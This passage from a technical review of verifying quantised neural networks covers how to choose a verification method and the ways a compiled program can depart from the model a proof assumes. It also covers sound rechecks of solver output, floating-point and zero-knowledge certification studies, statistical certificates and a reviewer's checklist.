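No 8-bit network resembles this construction. When the format is fixed, a counterexample is a short list of numbers, and running the network confirms it quickly. This is the main reason Alsmann and colleagues can place the problem in NP. They also point out that the earlier result is only a lower bound, which many readers have misunderstood. The unusual case could matter if someone imports a network with a stated bit width, since the width is then a separate number. For ordinary deployments, the hardness result gives no reason to prefer one exact solver over another.

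### Is there a direct comparison?

No published test seems to compare quadratic constraints with these other methods on the same multi-bit quantised networks. The closest is Yang and colleagues' experiment on one-bit networks, but it concerned robustness and provides little evidence about error bounds.

Zhang and colleagues discuss the semidefinite programme of Li and colleagues, but set it aside because of its size limits, without running it. They also describe it slightly inaccurately as analysing fully quantised networks, although Li and colleagues left out the rounding of activations.

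QEBVerif handled larger networks. Its symbolic tracking took 274 seconds for 4,096 hidden neurons per network, while the semidefinite programme took 88 seconds for 40. The tightness of the bounds would be easy to compare on the small networks. They have one input between −1 and 1 and a step of 1/4, so a truncating quantiser gives the quantised network only nine possible inputs. Between thresholds, the quantised network's output is constant and the original network's output is piecewise linear with a few bends. Checking the error at the bends and thresholds would therefore give the true worst case, which could be compared with each method's bound.

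### Which method to use

For most error bounds on ReLU networks, difference tracking followed by integer programming is the best-supported choice. Quadratic constraints are more useful when the claim or the system does not suit an integer programme, as with smooth activations such as tanh, a bound that grows with the size of the input, or a feedback loop that runs indefinitely. They also let one proof cover every quantiser that satisfies the same inequalities, including those that round at random.

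The sizes in the table are roughly the largest in the published tests, not firm limits. The recommendations rest partly on judgement, particularly where no direct comparison exists.

| Claim | Hidden neurons | Bits | Input region | Start with | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error bound | Up to 4,000 | 8 to 10 | Small | Symbolic difference tracking | Integer programming, up to about 1,000 neurons |
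| Error bound | Up to 300 | 4 to 6 | Small | Interval tracking and constrained zonotopes, keeping the tighter result | Integer programming |
| Error bound | Any | Any | Large | Splitting the region, then one of the rows above | A smaller region |
| Output range or margin | Hundreds | 4 to 10 | Small | Constrained zonotopes for the quantised network alone | Integer programming |
| Property of individual bits | About 100 | Fixed format | Small | Bit-vector solver | A smaller region |
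| Robustness | About 1,000 | 1 | Small | Exact solver with a time limit | Semidefinite programme with the extra products |
| Error bound with smooth activations | Tens | Any | Bounded | Quadratic constraints | Constraints fitted to the activation |
| Stability of a feedback loop | Tens | Any | Bounded or unbounded | Quadratic constraints | A smaller step |

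## Checking that the certificate covers the deployed program

Whichever method a verifier uses, it proves properties of a mathematical model of the quantised network. A compiler turns the network into code, which may round in places where the model does not. Two mismatches discussed earlier are confusing floor with truncation and assuming a fixed quantisation step when the program computes it from the data. Others are harder to spot because they change outputs rarely or by a single step.

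### Where the code and the model differ

The cases below are invented. Most use the integer neuron from the first section, which multiplies its accumulated total by M = 0.004 and rounds to an 8-bit output with a step of 0.05.

A total of 5,125 rescales to exactly 20.5, a tie between 20 and 21. Code that rounds ties up returns 21, and code that rounds them to the even neighbour returns 20. The error band and the sector hold for both, but anything the verifier computes with its own copy of the quantiser can be wrong if that copy rounds ties differently from the hardware. For example, if the neuron's totals lie between 4,900 and 5,125, a verifier that rounds ties to even gets 20 at both ends and replaces the quantiser with a constant, although the hardware can return 21. The mismatch shows as occasional differences of exactly one step. To fix it, the verifier should round a tie up at the upper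 end of an interval and down at the lower end. Ties are common in integer code. If M were 2⁻⁷, one total in every 128 would be a tie.

The program stores the rescaling multiplier M as 0.512 × 2⁻⁷. If it kept only 8 bits of the first factor, 0.512 would become 131/256 and M would fall from 0.004 to about 0.003998. A total of 63,650 should rescale to 254.6, but the program would get 254.46 and return 254, an error of −0.6 steps, which is outside the half-step band. The mismatch grows with the total, so tests with small totals don't reveal it. The best repair is to use the stored multiplier in the verifier's equations, like a rounded weight. Otherwise the band has to widen by the error in M times the largest total. With a 31-bit factor, the extra width is less than a millionth of a step.

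Some code also rounds twice, once after the multiplication and again after the shift. With a factor of 0.6 and a 7-bit shift, a total of 106 gives 63.6, which rounds to 64, and 64/128 is a tie that rounds up to 1. The exact value is 63.6/128, or about 0.497, so the error is about 0.503 steps. For a shift of s bits, the band must widen from ½ to ½ + 2⁻⁽ˢ⁺¹⁾ steps.

**Accumulator overflow.** The neuron's weight is 74 after subtracting the zero point. Two such weights with inputs of 255 give a total of 37,740, which should produce an output of 151 steps. A 16-bit accumulator stops at 32,767 and wraps round to −27,796, which the clamp turns into 0. No wider band can sensibly cover an error of 151 steps, so the verifier has to prove that overflow cannot happen. It is enough that

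Σ|wⱼ| · max|xⱼ| + |b| ≤ 2³¹ − 1

for a 32-bit accumulator, with all quantities as integers. If every product is at most 128 × 255 and there is no bias, up to 65,793 inputs are safe. The absolute values matter when the accumulator saturates, because an intermediate total can hit the limit even if the final one would fit. With wrap-around, intermediate overflow does no harm as long as the final total fits.

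A compiler that fuses two operations can remove the rounding between them. Suppose Δ = 1/4 and two branches each deliver 0.12 to an addition. Rounding each branch first gives a sum of 0, while adding first gives 0.24, which rounds to 0.25. A model with two roundings has an error bound of Δ, which covers both programs. A model of the fused program has a bound of only 0.125, which is too small for the unfused program's error of 0.24. The verifier therefore needs one error band for each rounding in the compiled program. It should also read the weights from the compiled file, since fusion can multiply them by a scaling factor before they are rounded.

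Batch size can change which code runs. In *ProCerDCL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested networks compiled with TensorRT, Nvidia's inference compiler, which selects different kernels (low-level routines) for different batch sizes. In 32-bit floating point, running perturbed digit images one at a time instead of in batches of 256 changed 4 of 25,088 classifications.

Developers often test a quantised network with a simulation that rounds values to the grid but sums them in floating point. A 32-bit float can represent every integer only up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, and adding 1 to that number leaves it unchanged. Suppose a layer with about 2,000 inputs first accumulates 2²⁴, then adds 1 a thousand times, then subtracts 2²⁴. The integer program gets 1000, or 4 output steps, while the simulation gets 0. This difference appears only in wide layers with large totals that cancel. If the integer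 program ships, its inequalities need no change, but tests of the simulation are not tests of the shipped program. If the simulation ships, the band needs an extra term for rounding error in the floating-point sum.

### Why a solver's answer is not yet a proof

A semidefinite solver works in floating point and stops when the matrix condition holds to within a tolerance, so the matrix it returns may have a slightly positive eigenvalue. The proof requires every eigenvalue to be zero or negative.

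In the one-weight example, the best multipliers were β = 1 and τ = σ = 0, with γ = 1/16. Suppose the solver returns β = 0.99999. The upper block of the matrix is then

10⁻⁵ × [ 1 −1 ; −1 1 ],

which has an eigenvalue of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Raising γ alone cannot fix this, because γ appears only in the bottom-right entry. The verifier also has to use limits on the variables. Here |x| ≤ 1 and |q| ≤ 1, so if no eigenvalue exceeds ρ, then

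vᵀMv ≤ ρ(x² + q² + 1) ≤ 3ρ.

Raising γ by 3ρ = 0.00006 restores the proof, and the error bound rises from 0.25 to about 0.2501.

The correction can be larger. With 83 entries of magnitude up to 100 and ρ = 10⁻⁷, it adds 0.083 to the squared error bound. If a solver reported an error bound of 0.1, the proven bound would be 0.305.

For a full-size programme, the repair goes as follows:

1. Fix the multipliers as exact fractions. Set any negative multiplier of an inequality to zero.
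2. Rebuild M in exact arithmetic from the deployed weights.
3. In ordinary floating point, find a matrix L with LLᵀ ≈ −M. If the factorisation fails, add a small multiple of the identity to −M and try again.
4. In exact or interval arithmetic, compute R = −M − LLᵀ, and let ρ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of R. Since LLᵀ has no negative eigenvalue, however inaccurate L is, no eigenvalue of M exceeds ρ.
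5. Raise γ by ρ(1 + ΣBᵢ²), where Bᵢ is a proven limit on the magnitude of variable i.

Interval arithmetic is faster than exact fractions and is still sound if it rounds every range outwards. An implementer can also enlarge the bound by raising γ and the multipliers of the range constraints a little at a time until an exact test of the matrix passes. If the enlarged bound is too loose, the implementer can solve again and require every eigenvalue to be below, say, −10⁻⁶, to leave room for the solver's errors. A stability proof over an unbounded region needs such a margin because it has no limits Bᵢ.

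*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) splits the computation similarly when bounding the norms of weight matrices. The large matrix products run in 64-bit floating point with a proven limit on their rounding error, and the remaining steps use exact fractions. For a network that classifies colour photographs, this took 19.5 seconds, compared with tens of hours for exact arithmetic throughout. On three image models, the two methods' bounds agreed to within a relative difference of 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

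### Real-arithmetic proofs and finite-precision programs

An exact recheck removes the verifier's rounding errors but doesn't account for rounding that the model leaves out. Murray separated the two by testing a formally verified certifier on networks that ran in 32-bit floating point. The certifier computes in exact fractions and treats the network as doing the same.

For each of three image classifiers, the search found 30 certified inputs that had a differently classified input within the certified radius. Those radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search over 8-bit images found no false certificates.

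Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding large constants to its last hidden layer and having the output layer cancel them in exact arithmetic. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the search found an image within the radius that the classifier labelled differently. The same change to the photograph classifier produced 370 false certificates, 7.9 per cent of those issued. The certifier could not detect the change because the added constants affect neither the Lipschitz constants nor, in exact arithmetic, the margins.

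Murray's remedy resembles the two-stage proof in the section on certified radius. It certifies an input if

m̂ − Lε − E₀ − E₁ > 0,

where m̂ is the margin that the running program reports, ε is the radius, E₀ bounds the margin's rounding error at the chosen input and E₁ bounds it anywhere within the radius. Two error terms are necessary because the proof starts from the program's own margin. The bounds grow from layer to layer by the same kind of recursion as before, except that floating-point error also scales with the size of the activations. A separate condition rules out overflow.

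The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified at 32-bit precision. The last column uses a 64-bit run of the same network to tighten the error terms.

| Task | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Colour photographs | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| Particle physics | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
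| Characters, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The new check rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. The photograph classifier loses the most, which Murray attributes to inputs that are large compared with the perturbation. The network's size does not explain the loss, since the 62-class network has the same architecture and loses less. The method certifies nothing at 16-bit precision. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that issues the certificates is not verified.

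Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that a verifier can bound the real-valued network correctly and still fail to bound the deployed program, because floating-point sums depend on the precision and order of operations, which can both vary between machines. They argue that the deployment environment should be part of the verification problem. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, because its rounding error can be bounded.

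With true integer kernels, one proof can cover several machines if they use the same rescaling and rounding, because integer addition gives the same total in any order unless the accumulator saturates. A network with a few floating-point layers between its integer layers loses this advantage in the floating-point part.

### Verifiers that are themselves quantised

Sometimes the verifier has to round as well. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system for proving that a network is robust without revealing its weights. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that convinces a checker of a statement without disclosing the private data behind it. PANDA proves that CROWN, a widely used bound-propagation method, ran correctly and reached the required bound. The proofs work with integers, so PANDA quantises the whole calculation.

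To change a number's scale from S to S′, PANDA replaces the stored integer k with k′ = ⌊S′k/S⌋ and proves that

S′k = Sk′ + r, with 0 ≤ r < S.

The remainder check shows that the rounding followed the rule, but not that the result is still a valid bound. Suppose an upper bound of 0.304 is stored as 304 at scale 1,000 and converted to scale 100. The new integer is 30 and the remainder is 400, so the check passes, but the bound has dropped to 0.30. A neuron that reaches 0.303 would violate it. A sound version would round upper bounds up and lower bounds down.

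An accepted proof shows that the quantised network is robust only if the constraints are numerically sound, which Zhong and colleagues say they "have not established". They instead measured how far PANDA's output bounds drifted from CROWN's. With 14 bits, the average drift ranged from −0.29 to 6.33 per cent across the models in their main results. In a single test on a tiny network with 8 bits, it was −12.6 per cent.

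The experiments tested PANDA only on claims that CROWN had already certified, and PANDA certified all of them, on networks with up to 2.9 million parameters. These tests could reveal certificates lost to rounding, but not false certificates, which would appear among the claims that CROWN rejects. Zhong and colleagues suggest that another system, Azkaban, might close this gap. They describe its fixed-point interval analysis as provably sound.

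### Tests that can expose an error

A quantiser has few enough output levels to test completely. With ties rounding up, the example neuron returns level k for totals from 250k − 125 to 250k + 124, except at the lowest and highest levels, where the output is clamped. Running the compiled kernel at both ends of the range for each of the 256 levels tests both sides of every threshold. As with the fitted constraints, checking these endpoints is enough for the error band and the sector.

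Those end points rely on the assumption that the thresholds match the model. Running every total from −1,000 to 65,000 avoids that assumption and needs only 66,001 evaluations. It would catch the 8-bit multiplier, whose errors leave the band at high levels. The test should run on the target device and include negative totals, ties and values beyond both clamps. It is also worth testing a deliberately wrong kernel, such as one that uses floor, to confirm that it fails.

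To test the whole certificate, a reviewer can search for an input at which the error exceeds the bound. Random inputs and the corners of the region are easy starting points. The quantised network's gradients are a poor guide, so the search can follow the original network's gradients and then move single coordinates across nearby thresholds. Another method, used by Murray, is to cross the class boundary and then bisect back towards the starting image. Any violation needs rechecking in exact arithmetic by code independent of the search, as in Murray's study. A confirmed violation proves that something in the certificate is wrong. If the search finds none, the ratio of the bound to the largest observed error gives an upper limit on how loose the bound is.

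Accuracy on a test set is weak evidence that the certificate covers the deployed program. In the ProCerDCL experiments, changing one layer's weights by a relative 2 per cent during compilation altered none of 1,000 test predictions, and a 20 per cent change altered one.

### Statistical certificates

ProCerDCL treats the compiled network as a black box. It draws random inputs from a fixed distribution, checks each for a violation (for instance, a class that differs from the original network's) and tests whether the probability p of a violation is below a threshold θ. The tool reports "yes" if it finds that p ≤ θ, "no" if it finds that p exceeds θ by more than a chosen gap, and otherwise gives no verdict. The probability of each kind of wrong answer is at most a chosen limit, such as 1 per cent.

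Passing a modest number of tests is not enough to show that the certificate covers the deployed program. If the true violation rate is 1 per cent, 100 independent draws contain no violations about 37 per cent of the time.

For 8-bit networks, Li, Zhang and colleagues looked for the largest tested radius at which random perturbations changed the class with probability at most 1 per cent. With simulated quantisation, the tool found a usable radius for 397 of 400 inputs. With true 8-bit TensorRT engines, it found one for 100 and 99 out of 100 inputs on two networks. The typical radii were close to the simulated ones, at 9.5 against 10.6 on one network and 26.0 against 24.4 on the other. These results suggest that simulation may be a useful rough guide, but they don't show that it agrees with the true engines on individual inputs.

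These radii are not certified in the sense used so far. An attack changed the class on the same 8-bit engines for 55.3 and 65.3 per cent of 300 inputs. In the simulated networks, the statistical radius was generally larger than the perturbation the attack needed. A region can therefore get a "yes" even though it contains a known adversarial input, because random draws almost never hit that input. The confidence level also applies to only one radius at a time. In the main experiments, a search over many radii had an overall confidence of only 68 to 78 per cent unless it divided the error allowance among them.

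One advantage of the statistical test over a proof is that it runs the real program, including any compiler bugs that the mathematical model omits. The test is useful alongside a certificate, but its result is not a worst-case guarantee.

### A reviewer's checklist

1. **Claim.** The certificate names the property, the input region, the norm and the units. It says whether it covers all real inputs or only grid points.
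2. **Constants.** Weights, biases, scales, zero points and rescaling multipliers come from the compiled file.
3. **Rounding.** Each rounding in the compiled program has its own constraint, with a width that allows for double rounding. Tests include negative numbers and ties.
4. **Range.** The proof models every clamp or shows that it stays inactive. If the program computes a step from the data, the proof uses the largest step in the region.
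5. **Accumulators.** A calculation with absolute values rules out overflow in every layer.
6. **Intervals.** The verifier computes them separately for the original and quantised networks and rounds them outwards.
7. **Solver output.** The submission includes the multipliers, an exact or interval check of the matrix, and the enlarged bound.
8. **Kernel test.** Results from the target device cover every output level and both sides of each threshold. A deliberately faulty kernel fails the same test.
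9. **Counterexample search.** The report gives the method, the number of inputs and the largest error found.
10. **Environment.** The certificate lists the hardware, compiler version, batch size and any layers that still run in floating point. A change to any of these triggers a new check.
11. **Statistical evidence.** It appears separately from the proof, with its distribution, threshold and confidence level.
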